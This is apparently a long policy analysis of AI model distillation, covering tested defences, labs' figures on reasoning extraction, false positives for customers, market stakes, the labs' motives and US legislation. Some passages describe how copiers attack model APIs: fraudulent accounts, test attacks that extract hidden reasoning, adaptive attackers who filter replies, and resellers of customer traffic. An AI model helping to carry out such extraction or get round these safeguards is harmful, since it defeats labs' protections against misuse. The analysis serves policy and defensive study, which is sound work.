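| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | – |
| Light paraphrase | 66.0% | 92.7% | 8.08 | 3.0% |
| Moderate paraphrase | 63.4% | 90.9% | 8.24 | 3.4% |
| Heavy paraphrase | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7.0% |
| 5% wrong answers | 66.6% | 91.5% | 7.84 | 1.7% |
| 15% wrong answers | 65.6% | 89.0% | 7.75 | 5.2% |
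| 30% wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 9.8% |
| Working removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 31.1% |
| 512-token limit | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 4.6% |
| 1,024-token limit | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 | 1.4% |

Removing the working from answers was the only defence that did the student much harm, and it did so only in mathematics. Paraphrasing failed because the student learns almost the same thing from a reworded correct answer as from the original. Poisoning, or deliberately putting errors in some replies, made the student slightly worse at conversation but hurt customers more. When 30% of the replies were wrong, the teacher's mathematics score fell by nearly a quarter. None of the defences reduced the student's coding performance by more than 3%, probably because a short program already contains the logic a student needs.

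Jiang's results may exaggerate how much hiding traces hinders distillation. Removing the working cut the teacher's mathematics score from 78.4% to 12.6%, which Jiang counts as harm to honest users. But deleting the steps after a model has finished them shouldn't change its answer, and customers of OpenAI and Anthropic still get correct answers when the trace is hidden. Jiang's method may often have damaged the answer along with the steps. If so, the student scored only 31.4% partly because it learned from many bad answers.

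The experiment may also understate how well the other defences work. The table has no score for the student before distillation. Alibaba had reported that the same model scored 75.5% on a larger version of the mathematics test, though under different conditions. The student may therefore have had little mathematics to learn from the teacher even without a defence, which would leave little improvement for any defence to prevent.

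### What a fair test would include

Jiang tested only a naive copier, who sends each prompt once and trains on every reply. A more careful copier would discard bad replies, so protection in practice would be even weaker than in this test. In research on jailbreaks and on attacks against image classifiers, defences likewise worked against a fixed attack but failed once attackers adapted.

Libon and colleagues argue that any claim about a defence should specify how many requests the attacker can make, how many different prompts it has, and which API features it can use. Requests and prompts need separate limits because good prompts are often harder to get than extra replies. The features matter because they vary between companies. Some let customers write the beginning of the model's reply, for example, while Anthropic withdrew this option with Claude Opus 4.6. A fair test should also place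 no limit on what the attacker does on its own computers, since the lab can't prevent it.

Libon and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling with the same models and the same 5,231 school mathematics problems that its inventors had used. Basic cleaning of the collected text, with no additional requests, made the student model significantly more accurate than in the original test. The original result therefore overstated the protection, even against the weak attacker it assumed. They worry that lawyers and policymakers will rely on defences that nobody has tested against a capable attacker.

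### What the labs' figures measure

| Published figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: down 90% to 99% | Reasoning text that distillers extracted from Claude |
| Anthropic: under 0.1% | Legitimate requests that the classifier wrongly flags |
| OpenAI: from 54.0% to 0.2% | Success of test attacks on the reasoning behind earlier requests |
| OpenAI: from 22.9% to 0.9% | Success of test attacks on the reasoning behind the current request |

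Anthropic describes its main figure as early evidence about "data harvested by distillers". Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes a narrower version, in which the number of reasoning tokens extracted is 10 to 100 times lower. Distillers could therefore still be extracting finished code, answers and grades at the old rate. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects, so the figure would overstate the reduction if a distiller found an undetected route.

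OpenAI's percentages come from its own simulated attacks, not from customers' traffic. They compare GPT-6 Astra, released in September, with GPT-6.2 Astra. The figure for earlier requests is an average over several tests, according to 日本時事新聞. The figure for current requests comes from DoNews, which says that six models carried out the attacks. OpenAI traced a campaign against its hidden reasoning back to early July, but GPT-6 Astra, released two months later, still revealed its earlier reasoning in more than half of the tests.

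The improvement is large, but a copier can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds independently, collecting 1,000 traces would take about 4,400 attempts at a success rate of 22.9% and about 111,000 at 0.9%. A large campaign could manage that many, but every failure gives the lab another chance to spot the account, and also costs the copier money if the lab charges for blocked requests. The low success rate is therefore most useful when combined with bans and charges. The rate could also rise again if copiers find a new kind of attack.

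### How much data would be left?

Alibaba's campaign produced 28.8 million exchanges in 45 days, by Anthropic's count. A 90% cut would leave 2.88 million, and a 99% cut would leave 288,000. This assumes the cut applies to whole exchanges, although Anthropic's figure covers reasoning text.

| Dataset | Examples |
|---|---|
| s1 | 1,000 |
| Alpaca | 52,000 |
| *Alibaba's campaign after a 99% cut* | *288,000* |
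| DeepSeek's distilled models | 800,000 |
| *Alibaba's campaign after a 90% cut* | *2.88 million* |

Even the smaller remainder is far more than s1 needed to teach a model to reason at length. s1 also tested how much the choice of examples matters. Its student scored 50.0% on AIME after training on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, and 36.7% after training on 1,000 random ones. Training on the whole pool of 59,000 raised the score only to 53.3%, one more problem out of 30 than with the chosen 1,000.

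A copier can't fully choose which requests get past a lab's defences, so the exchanges it collects might be closer to the random sample. If the classifier lets through mostly easy questions, those exchanges will be of little use for training. A copier who wants a model that can repair software in many languages, operate tools and find security flaws also needs good examples of each. Spread over 1,000 types of task, 288,000 exchanges would provide 288 examples of each type. Other uses of a teacher model, such as grading attempts during reinforcement learning, also require many exchanges.

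The defences may matter more for the delay they cause. Alibaba's accounts averaged 640,000 exchanges a day, so they could have matched the size of DeepSeek's set of 800,000 in about 30 hours. If the defences cut that rate by 90%, it would take 12 or 13 days, and if they cut it by 99%, it would take 125. A two-week delay would hardly affect when a model comes out, but four months is about as long as the shorter estimates of Chinese developers' lag behind American models. So whether the defences matter could depend on which end of Anthropic's range is right.

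### Where copiers can go instead

According to 许, Anthropic admits that its own defences may achieve little if copiers move to models with weaker protection, and it has urged other developers and the platforms that host models to build similar defences. But companies have a financial incentive to keep weaker defences, because they could collect the revenue that Anthropic turns away. Anthropic says it gave up "meaningful" revenue by refusing distillers' traffic, which amounted to trillions of tokens. At $15 to $50 per million tokens, each trillion would be worth $15 million to $50 million.

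Anthropic's defences still set a copier back if they force it to switch to a worse teacher model. But if another company sells a similarly capable model with weaker defences, Anthropic's efforts will do little more than make the copier change suppliers.

Rivals can also get training data from resellers. A transfer station can save its ordinary customers' exchanges with a model and sell them, as vendors did when SenseTime bought conversations with Claude. The classifier cannot detect an attack in these exchanges, because the requests come from real programmers who want help. The requests are also varied, which makes them good training material. Hiding the model's reasoning makes the exchanges less valuable, and banning accounts helps if the lab can find the reseller.

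The defences also came too late for much of the data. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, before it announced the new measures. Copiers can keep training on what they saved, although it will become less useful as better models appear.

### The burden on honest customers

A false-positive rate of 0.1% can still affect many tasks, because an agent may send hundreds of requests to finish one. If mistakes occurred at random at that rate, an agent that made 200 requests would have an 18% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once. A company that sent a million requests could have 1,000 wrongly blocked and would have to pay for them. In practice, the mistakes probably fall mostly on customers whose work resembles copying, such as developers who ask Claude to explain in detail why an agent failed, and the false-positive rate for these customers could be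 much higher than the average.

Pattern detection carries a similar risk for companies that run repetitive tests. On 24 November, an anonymous user of the forum Hacker News asked how a company could prove it was not distilling Claude. The user said Anthropic had accused the company and given it 24 hours to show otherwise, although the company trained no models. The user suspected that the company's automatic tests, which ran whenever it changed its AI settings, had prompted the accusation.

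KIberblick's *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (2026) points out that nothing supports this account. The user did not publish Anthropic's message or return to the discussion, and Anthropic had not commented two days later. Still, the story is plausible and describes a real problem. A company can show an auditor what it has trained, but one that has trained nothing can't easily prove it within a day. Advance notice, a human reviewer and a way to appeal would be a small burden on Anthropic compared with what a customer loses when its product stops working.

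These defences could also harm academics who run benchmarks. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, warns that badly drafted laws against distillation could make ordinary academic benchmarking a crime. An automatic ban by a lab would be less severe, but it could still end a study halfway through. American officials have advised altering the replies sent to suspected copiers. This would be worse than a ban for a researcher suspected by mistake, who might unknowingly publish results based on altered replies.

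### Fewer traces or fewer unguarded models?

The labs' figures all concern what leaves their own systems, but the safety argument requires evidence about what other developers release, and when. A 99% fall in extraction might not prevent any dangerous releases if copiers already have enough data, switch to another teacher model or develop the capability themselves.

Zhipu, for example, tried to copy hacking skills from Claude Fable 5 but abandoned the attempt. Anthropic's defence succeeded as measured by extraction, yet within weeks Zhipu released GLM-5.3, which was very good at writing exploits anyway. If Zhipu had succeeded with Fable, the model might have been even better at hacking or might have arrived sooner, but we can't work out how much better or sooner from the fall in extraction.

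A lab could get closer to the answer by training two copies of an open model, one on the text that a realistic copier would have collected before the new measures and the other on the text that the same copier could collect now. If the first model were still much better at hacking after both had gone through reinforcement learning, that would show that the defences protect the dangerous skill itself. To learn whether the defences also reduce the number of unguarded models, researchers would have to follow several developers' releases over a year or more, and separate the effect of the defences from the effects of chip shortages and the developers' own research.

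## What do the restrictions do for the labs' market position?

The restrictions protect the labs' prices for as long as they delay a cheap substitute. That could be worth a lot, although Chinese models have so far won a much larger share of usage than of spending. A lab could also want the delay for safety, because it gives defenders time to prepare, so the design of the restrictions is better evidence of its motives than the value of the delay. The contractual bans on distillation look mainly commercial, but sales alone do not easily explain the filters on dangerous subjects or Anthropic's refusal to serve Chinese-owned companies.

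### What the labs could lose

Chinese open-weight models cost much less than the leading closed ones. The table shows August 2026 prices per million tokens of input, the text a customer sends to the model.

| Model | Developer | Input price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | about $10 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | $5.00 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Zhipu | $0.15 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek | $0.14 |

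The prices for Fable and GLM come from Nolan's *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026), and the other two come from Fortune (2026). The table exaggerates the price gap between models of similar ability, because Flash models are the developers' budget versions. An employee of OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to many models, said Chinese open models are usually 60% to 90% cheaper, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*.

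OpenAI and Anthropic have cut their API prices roughly in half since August, according to SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch story. The summary also says Anthropic told investors in its IPO prospectus that price cuts had reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million. But Chinese models were only one source of pressure. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz blames Anthropic's slower third quarter partly on its own unpopular models and on the strength of OpenAI's Astra.

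Chinese models already lead on OpenRouter. In the week to 22 November, six Chinese models accounted for 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens customers used there, and the three American models in the top nine for 19 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. Among American companies using OpenRouter, the Chinese models' share of tokens rose to 60% from below 10% a year earlier, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*. However, OpenRouter attracts customers who compare prices, and its figures exclude everyone who buys directly from Anthropic or OpenAI.

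The labs' position looks much stronger when measured by spending. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, based its November report on a survey of nearly 400 American business decision-makers. Open models handled 19% of American businesses' tokens, up from 11% a year earlier, but their share of spending on models fell from 6% to 4% (岳, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, 2026). Chinese models received 89% of the spending on open models, and Moonshot's Kimi alone received 61%. Over the same year, Anthropic's share of business spending on model APIs rose from 40% to 55%. Menlo has an interest in such findings because it invests in Anthropic (财联社, *Anthropic投资人：美国企业的开源支出账单近9成流向中国公司*, 2026).

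Menlo's figures allow a rough estimate of the sales at stake. A million tokens cost an average of $0.13 from an open model and $0.70 from a closed one. If businesses had bought all their open-model tokens from closed labs at $0.70, the labs would have sold 100 tokens for every 81 they actually sold, and earned about 23% more. At five times the price, many businesses would have bought fewer tokens, so the lost sales are probably smaller. But the estimate leaves out any discounts the labs gave to keep customers.

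Anthropic, for example, lost the business of Lindy, a start-up with just over two dozen employees. Lindy was spending more on Anthropic's models than on its payroll until its chief executive, Flo Crivello, moved all its traffic to DeepSeek-V4. He told NPR that the new model was "just 10x cheaper", according to WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*. At that ratio, the company now serving Lindy would have gained about $1 for every $10 Anthropic lost.

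This is why cheap models can hurt the labs' revenue without making their developers rich. DeepSeek's revenue in the first seven months of 2026 was about $71 million, according to a report that Nolan cites, while Anthropic earned $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone. DeepSeek's API business had a gross margin of 83%, so it wasn't selling the API below the cost of running it. *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (Axios, July 2026) described Silicon Valley's fear that American models could become expensive niche products.

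Distillation mainly reduces the cost of developing a model. The cost of running one depends on its size and engineering, so distillation probably isn't why DeepSeek's models are cheap to run. Without distillation, they might have been just as cheap but less capable, and fewer customers would have found them good enough.

A rival's model may only need to be good enough to compete. Ara Kharazian, the lead economist at Ramp, a company that processes business spending, found that Fable 5 made up only 11.4% of Ramp customers' spending on Anthropic's models. Most of the money went to less capable models, which followers can match sooner. Kharazian argues that businesses won't pay extra for the best model when a cheaper one can do the job. Fable had only recently returned to general sale, though, so its share may have grown since.

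Some customers also want weights they can alter themselves, which open models provide and the closed labs don't sell. Thomson Reuters moved document-review work from Claude to a model it had built by adapting Alibaba's Qwen. Harvey, a legal software company backed by OpenAI, built a model on Kimi K3 and said the model beat Fable 5 on complex legal tasks. Anthropic and OpenAI might lose such customers even if they charged much less.

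Nolan reports that, as of August, Kharazian had found no sign that open models were reducing spending on OpenAI or Anthropic. But growth then slowed sharply. Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that businesses' AI spending rose only 1.65% in October. When the market grows this slowly, a lab has to win more of its new sales from competitors, and cheap substitutes become a greater threat.

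### What a six-month delay is worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab earns $100 million a month from a new model while nothing comparable is on sale, and $40 million a month once a cheap copy appears. The restrictions delay the copy from the end of month three to the end of month nine.

| Copy appears after | Months at $100 million | Months at $40 million | First-year revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
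| 3 months | 3 | 9 | $660 million |
| 9 months | 9 | 3 | $1,020 million |

The six-month delay is worth $360 million, or $60 million a month. A lab that cared only about profit would therefore spend up to $30 million a month for a year on restrictions that achieved this delay, including the cost of classifiers and of turning customers away.

If the copied model is good at hacking and its developer publishes the weights, the same six months also give software companies time to find and repair flaws. A shorter delay usually reduces both the lab's gain and the time defenders have. If the rival would have built an equally good model by the end of month five without copying, the restrictions delay it by only two months, so the lab gains $120 million and defenders get two months. Because the same delay produces both benefits, even a perfect measurement of it couldn't show which one the lab wanted.

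Delaying a rival can benefit the lab commercially without doing much for public safety, and the reverse is also possible. If the rival keeps its weights private and guards the model as well as the lab does, the lab gains $360 million from the delay, but the public gains little. Defenders get six months to prepare if the delayed model is dangerous and would have been published, even when it would have won no customers from the lab and the lab therefore gains almost nothing. Chinese developers fall between these cases. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but it competes with Chinese models for customers such as Lindy.

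The drop in sales from $100 million to $40 million is much steeper than anything the labs have reported. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, when Moonshot and Zhipu released Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, though it might have grown faster without those releases.

The restrictions could weaken the labs' position in the long run. *The distillation panic*, an Interconnects essay by Nathan Lambert, relays an argument from Kevin Xu of Interconnected Capital that if Chinese developers depend on distillation, they may never learn the techniques they would need to overtake American labs, and cutting them off could force them to learn. This is speculative, and it fits badly with the evidence that the larger Chinese developers already run their own reinforcement learning. Even if Xu is right, a lab that expects to be sold or to go public within a year might care more about its short-term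 lead.

### Five tests of motive

A lab that mainly feared copies without safeguards would exempt rivals that have good safeguards, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't. OpenAI forbids customers to train a substitute for its models, however well they would protect it, and Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude despite OpenAI's safeguards. Checking rivals' safeguards would take work, but OpenAI already reviews companies that want to connect their customers directly to its models, so it could presumably review a few rivals too.

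The labs leave some room for safety research. A researcher who used GPT-6.2 to repeat Zhang and colleagues' experiment on passing refusals to small models would probably comply with OpenAI's current ban, because such models are hardly substitutes for GPT-6.2. The same experiment with Claude would need Anthropic's permission. Both labs also cooperate with some outside testers. This openness is only weak evidence of a safety motive, because a purely commercial lab could also allow academics to train small models without losing customers to them.

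The labs' contracts ban using outputs to train rival models on any subject, although labs concerned mainly about dangerous skills could limit the bans to subjects such as hacking and biology. A company that used GPT-6.2's outputs to train a rival travel-planning model would break the same rule as one that trained a rival hacking model. The labs' filters are much better targeted at dangerous skills, since they block requests about weapons and cyberattacks even from customers who would never compete. Labs also have commercial reasons to prevent a scandal, but one would expect a lab worried about harm to refuse such requests from paying customers.

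A lab could also license its outputs to rivals that accepted safety conditions, such as keeping their weights private, running filters and letting outside testers examine the model before release. OpenAI can grant exceptions and Anthropic can give permission, but neither has set out the conditions a competitor would have to meet. Such an arrangement is plausible. Nolan reports that Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google to let them host Kimi K3 for up to 30% of the resulting revenue, and that the parties were still discussing data access and audits of token use. An AI lab could negotiate audits of safeguards too.

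The price of such a licence would matter as much as its conditions. In the example above, even a lab with no interest in safety would sell its outputs for more than $360 million, since that would cover its lost sales. Accepting much less in return for strict safeguards would be good evidence that the lab cared about them. The labs have a reasonable excuse for not offering Moonshot a licence, because they could hardly enforce the conditions in China. Enforcement would be easier against a French or American developer.

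Anthropic does best at keeping its restrictions when they cost money. Its annualised revenue has grown about thirteenfold since it barred Chinese-owned companies in September 2025, reaching $67 billion in the third quarter. If the excluded customers were spending $250 million a year at the time, in line with the executive's estimate, and their spending had grown as fast as Anthropic's revenue, the ban would now cost Anthropic more than $3 billion a year in lost revenue. That is a rough guess, but it suggests that the policy has become expensive.

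Part of this cost could still be a good investment. If a customer pays a lab $20 million and uses the outputs to build a model that takes $100 million of the lab's sales, the lab is better off turning that customer away. But refusing revenue from Chinese-owned companies that would never build a model protects few sales, so that part of the cost is better evidence of a motive other than profit. The motive could be security, such as keeping Claude out of reach of Chinese intelligence services, which has more to do with China than with weak safeguards.

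Anthropic also treats the loss of customers with links to China as a business problem. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that future American rules could stop it from serving these customers, which would narrow its market. It would have less reason to list this as a risk if it saw only commercial gain in excluding them.

### The charge of regulatory capture

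Regulatory capture happens when rules meant to protect the public end up serving the industry they regulate. Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*, calls the current debate about distillation "largely a regulatory capture campaign". His main reason is that the only remedies under discussion would greatly benefit the companies asking for them. If the US government banned the Chinese models that Anthropic accuses of copying, Anthropic would lose some of its cheapest competitors.

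Lambert also objects that Anthropic published little technical evidence and combined it with recommendations to the government, when it could have shared the information and let others decide what to do. He accepts that the campaign may have started from a genuine business concern. He thinks Anthropic should protect its intellectual property, but that the labs should enforce their own limits without asking the government to secure their position.

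Lambert also has a stake in the outcome, because he helps build open models and a broad crackdown would make his work harder. He writes that the Olmo models his team has released were distilled from a mix of open and closed models. But people with different interests share his suspicion, including some who believe the accusations of copying. David Sacks, the Trump adviser, accused DeepSeek in 2025 of distilling OpenAI's models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) includes him among the critics who say that stricter scrutiny of open-weight models could amount to regulatory capture.

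An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai similarly concludes that the United States wants to keep the competitive order aligned with its own interests. It notes that the White House's April memo on distillation also promised to safeguard "free and fair market competition". The government stated this economic aim openly, so the quotation is better evidence of mixed motives than of a hidden one.

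The fact that a company would benefit from a rule is weak evidence against the rule. Stricter inspections would benefit an airline with excellent maintenance, and they would also make passengers safer. There is more reason for suspicion when a company prefers a rule that hurts only its rivals to one that would reduce the danger but also burden the company itself. For example, requiring every developer to test its safeguards before release would burden Anthropic and OpenAI too, while a ban on Chinese models would not.

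Lambert's sharpest argument is that a company with technology as powerful as Anthropic describes should be able to secure its own API. This doesn't quite follow, because a model that writes excellent code still can't easily distinguish a copier's request from an honest programmer's. Since he wrote in July, the labs have also done much of what he asked, adding new classifiers and limits on encrypted traces. If those defences work as well as Anthropic reports, its case for government help against distillation weakens.

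He is more persuasive when he says that a lab with a truly dangerous capability shouldn't offer it through a public API. Anthropic partly followed this principle in April 2026, when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, though Lambert notes that outsiders still got access. Other powerful models, including Fable 5, have gone on general sale. Once a lab sells a capability to the public, it has decided that the benefits and revenue justify some risk of misuse. It can still consistently oppose copies that lack its filters, but it can't consistently argue that only a trusted group should have the capability.

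### Do the labs object to what they do themselves?

Critics also accuse the labs of hypocrisy for training their own models on other people's work without permission. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. This came to about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*). The judge had ruled that training on the books was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not.

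Reddit's lawsuit against Anthropic is an even closer parallel, because Reddit, like Anthropic in its complaint against Chinese developers, alleges that a company took text for training after the service's owner had forbidden it. In June 2025, Reddit accused Anthropic of collecting users' posts in breach of the site's terms, and said that Anthropic's bots had visited the site more than 100,000 times after the company claimed to have blocked them. Anthropic disputes the claims.

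American developers also distil from each other. When Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI on 30 April 2026, OpenAI's lawyer asked whether Musk's company xAI had ever distilled OpenAI's technology. Musk answered that AI companies generally distil other AI companies. Asked whether that meant yes, he said "Partly", according to the exchange quoted by Interconnects. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) also treats this as an admission.

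Musk then called it standard to use other AIs "to validate your AI", according to a Reuters report cited by TechRound. Checking a model against a competitor's is different from training on the competitor's replies, so he may have been trying to soften the admission. His testimony is good evidence that xAI did some distillation, since he gave it under oath about his own company, but it doesn't establish how much xAI copied or whether it used false accounts.

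Lambert estimates, without survey data, that most smaller American start-ups and research groups have probably distilled from Claude, GPT or Gemini to some extent, and that the labs have rarely enforced their bans against them. If he's right, the labs' selective enforcement is consistent with either motive, because a small American start-up poses little threat to their sales or to national security. xAI would be a better test because it is both American and a serious competitor, but Musk's testimony doesn't show whether OpenAI knew about the copying at the time or tried to stop it.

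The labs' best reply is that deception is different from reading public text. Anyone can open a web page without an account, whereas the Chinese developers allegedly used thousands of false identities to buy a service that was closed to them. The evidence for the false accounts is fairly strong, although it comes mostly from the labs' own records. Lambert accepts much of this distinction. He wants people to call the conduct jailbreaking or abuse rather than a "distillation attack", because that term makes an ordinary technique sound criminal.

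This reply doesn't cover everything the labs did or forbid. Authors did not offer their books to the public on pirate sites, and Reddit says it had told Anthropic to stay away. The labs' terms also forbid distillation by a competitor that registers under its real name, pays the full price and uses the model normally, so deception can justify closing fraudulent accounts but not this wider ban.

A charge of hypocrisy also has little bearing on whether copying is dangerous. Anthropic could have treated authors badly and still be right that a model like GLM-5.3 helps attackers. The charge does more to weaken the labs' claims about fairness, such as OpenAI's complaint that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on its work, because authors could say much the same about OpenAI.

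### Does a lead pay for safety work?

Defenders of the labs can argue that commercial success helps safety. A lab with high revenue can hire safety researchers, test its models for longer and afford to delay a risky release. A lab that is losing customers to cheap copies might do less of each. Anthropic's legal form gives this argument some support. Its *Form S-1* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. However, that duty doesn't specify how much the company must spend on safety.

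The argument depends on what a lab does with extra revenue, and there is little evidence that Anthropic would spend much of it on safety. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, so a lack of money probably isn't limiting its safety research. He puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. He also reads the prospectus as playing down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety, while placing self-improving AI at the core of the business plan.

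Suppose a lab spent 5% of its additional revenue on safety (an invented figure). Of the $360 million it gained from a six-month delay, $18 million would go to safety work and $342 million to everything else, including more powerful models. Whether this made the public safer would depend on what each amount achieved. The labs could strengthen their argument by publishing how much they spend on safety and how that amount changes with revenue.

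## What have governments done about distillation?

The US government has mostly accused Chinese developers of distillation and advised American labs on how to stop it. Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, as of mid-October, the government had not put any company on the Entity List over copying. American suppliers need a licence to export controlled goods to the foreign firms on that list. In November the government issued binding rules, but they restrict computing power rather than distillation.

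| Measure in 2026 | Legal force | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| White House memorandum, 23 April | Policy statement | Nationality and deception |
| H.R. 8283, a House bill, 15 April | None unless enacted | Foreign copying of American models, with deception or a breach of terms |
| Presidential memorandum NSPM-11, June | Orders to the military and intelligence agencies | Nationality |
| Joint advisory, 8 September | Advice to American labs | Nationality and suspicious use |
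| AI Cyber Defense Act, a House bill, October | None unless enacted, then voluntary standards | Nationality |
| Rules on overseas data centres, November | Binding export rules | Nationality |
| House committees' report, 20 November | Recommendations | Nationality and American firms' dependence on Chinese models |

None of these measures depends on how well the copier guards its model.

### The White House memorandum

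Michael Kratsios signed the memorandum, which Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) described as the first major American response to the labs' complaints. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, it commits the administration to tell American companies about foreign attempts at distillation, help them coordinate their defences, work with them on best practices, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. The last commitment does not require the administration to adopt any of those measures.

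Kratsios gave both commercial and safety reasons. He wrote that copying lets foreign companies release products that seem to perform as well on some benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. He also wrote that it lets them "deliberately strip security protocols" from their models and undo whatever keeps a model "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", as ASIS International quotes him. Political neutrality has little to do with bioweapons or hacking. Stripping security protocols is more relevant, but anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards, whether or not it was distilled from another model. Kratsios also accepted that copied models don't match the full performance of the originals, according to Asia Times.

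In June, President Trump signed NSPM-11, which orders the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to protect leading American models from Chinese distillation, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. The order doesn't create a penalty for those who copy the models.

### What H.R. 8283 would punish

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 15 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version a week later by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it on 15 November, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. Unfinished bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the bill's supporters will have to start again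 unless Congress adds the text to another bill, such as the annual defence bill.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced, defines a "model extraction attack" as unauthorised extraction of a closed American model's capabilities to replicate, develop, train or improve another model. The extraction must also involve bypassing access controls, using false or unauthorised credentials, or breaking terms that specifically forbid training on the outputs. A developer that registers under its real name and pays full price can therefore still commit an attack by breaking those terms.

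The bill is aimed at companies based in or controlled from China or Russia, but its definition of an "entity of concern" also includes any other foreign person or company that carries out an attack. A museum in Nairobi would qualify if it trained a small cataloguing model on Claude's replies without Anthropic's permission, though nobody would sanction it. The definition excludes American companies, however much they copy. That includes xAI, one of OpenAI's most serious competitors, which Elon Musk admitted had partly distilled OpenAI's technology.

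If the bill became law, the State Department would have 180 days to identify attackers and the resellers that supply them with fraudulent accounts. It would publish the attackers' names for up to five years. A committee of government agencies would vote on whether to add offenders to the Entity List, and the president could freeze their American assets. Under the bill's original text, only attacks made after the first assessment would trigger a vote, so the 2026 campaigns alone wouldn't, but the president could still impose sanctions for them.

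The government would probably rely heavily on the labs for evidence. CBO's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), the bill's official cost estimate, assumes the equivalent of five extra full-time employees and $35 million in spending up to 2031. In February, Anthropic alone reported about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, far more than such a small team could investigate on its own. The bill forbids officials to publish confidential information from a lab without the lab's permission, so the public might never learn why a company was on the list.

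Critics quoted in the Taiwanese news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) want Congress to require a public summary of the evidence for each accusation. They also want it to limit the offence to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and to protect open-source development and safety research. Limiting the offence to fraud would be a clear improvement, because it would exclude the museum and anyone else who breaks a contract openly, while still covering almost everything Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing.

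It would also keep private companies from setting the scope of a federal sanctions law. When OpenAI rewrote its terms in October, it made clear that customers may not use its models to grade a competitor's training attempts. Under the original bill, a change like that could, without a vote in Congress, widen what counts as an attack.

According to Just Security, the official assessment could also establish how much each Chinese lab depends on distillation. That would help test the most uncertain premise of the labs' safety argument. But American officials can't order DeepSeek to hand over its training records, so they would need intelligence or informants to learn much more than the labs already know.

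### Advice to the labs

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and the FBI recommended three defences. Labs should look for suspicious behaviour, such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance or subscriptions with far more traffic than one person would generate. They should "subtly alter" replies to suspected copiers to make them less useful for training. They should also compare what they find with other labs, cloud companies and services that pass on requests.

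Some honest customers, such as a start-up whose programmers share a subscription, would show the warning signs. If a lab secretly altered the replies they received, they could complain that they had paid for a working product, and an advisory gives the lab no legal protection.

Competition law complicates the third recommendation. The labs exchange some information through the Frontier Model Forum, but according to Just Security they share little because they are unsure what antitrust law allows. The article argues that courts would probably accept a narrow exchange of technical warning signs, but cautious company lawyers will hold it back until the government gives clearer guidance. The Law Reform Institute, the author's organisation, has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for a statement like the one they issued on cybersecurity in 2014. The request is sensible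 if the exemption covers only things like the internet addresses of fake accounts. An exemption that let OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agree on which customers to refuse would threaten competition much more.

A bill introduced in October would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing between developers.

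The two sponsors give different reasons for the bill. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, argues that each month of delay gives the United States more time to build safeguards. Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, worries that China will stay six to twelve months behind, copy American work for 5% to 10% of the cost, and then overtake the United States when the American AI market falters. His argument is about money and national power, and it would apply equally if Chinese models had perfect safeguards.

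### What the labs asked for

OpenAI has supported legislation to sanction distillers, although Greg Brockman, its president, has also called distillation a technical problem. Anthropic has cited distillation as another reason for export controls on chips. Neither measure would put new duties on either company, which is one reason critics accuse them of regulatory capture.

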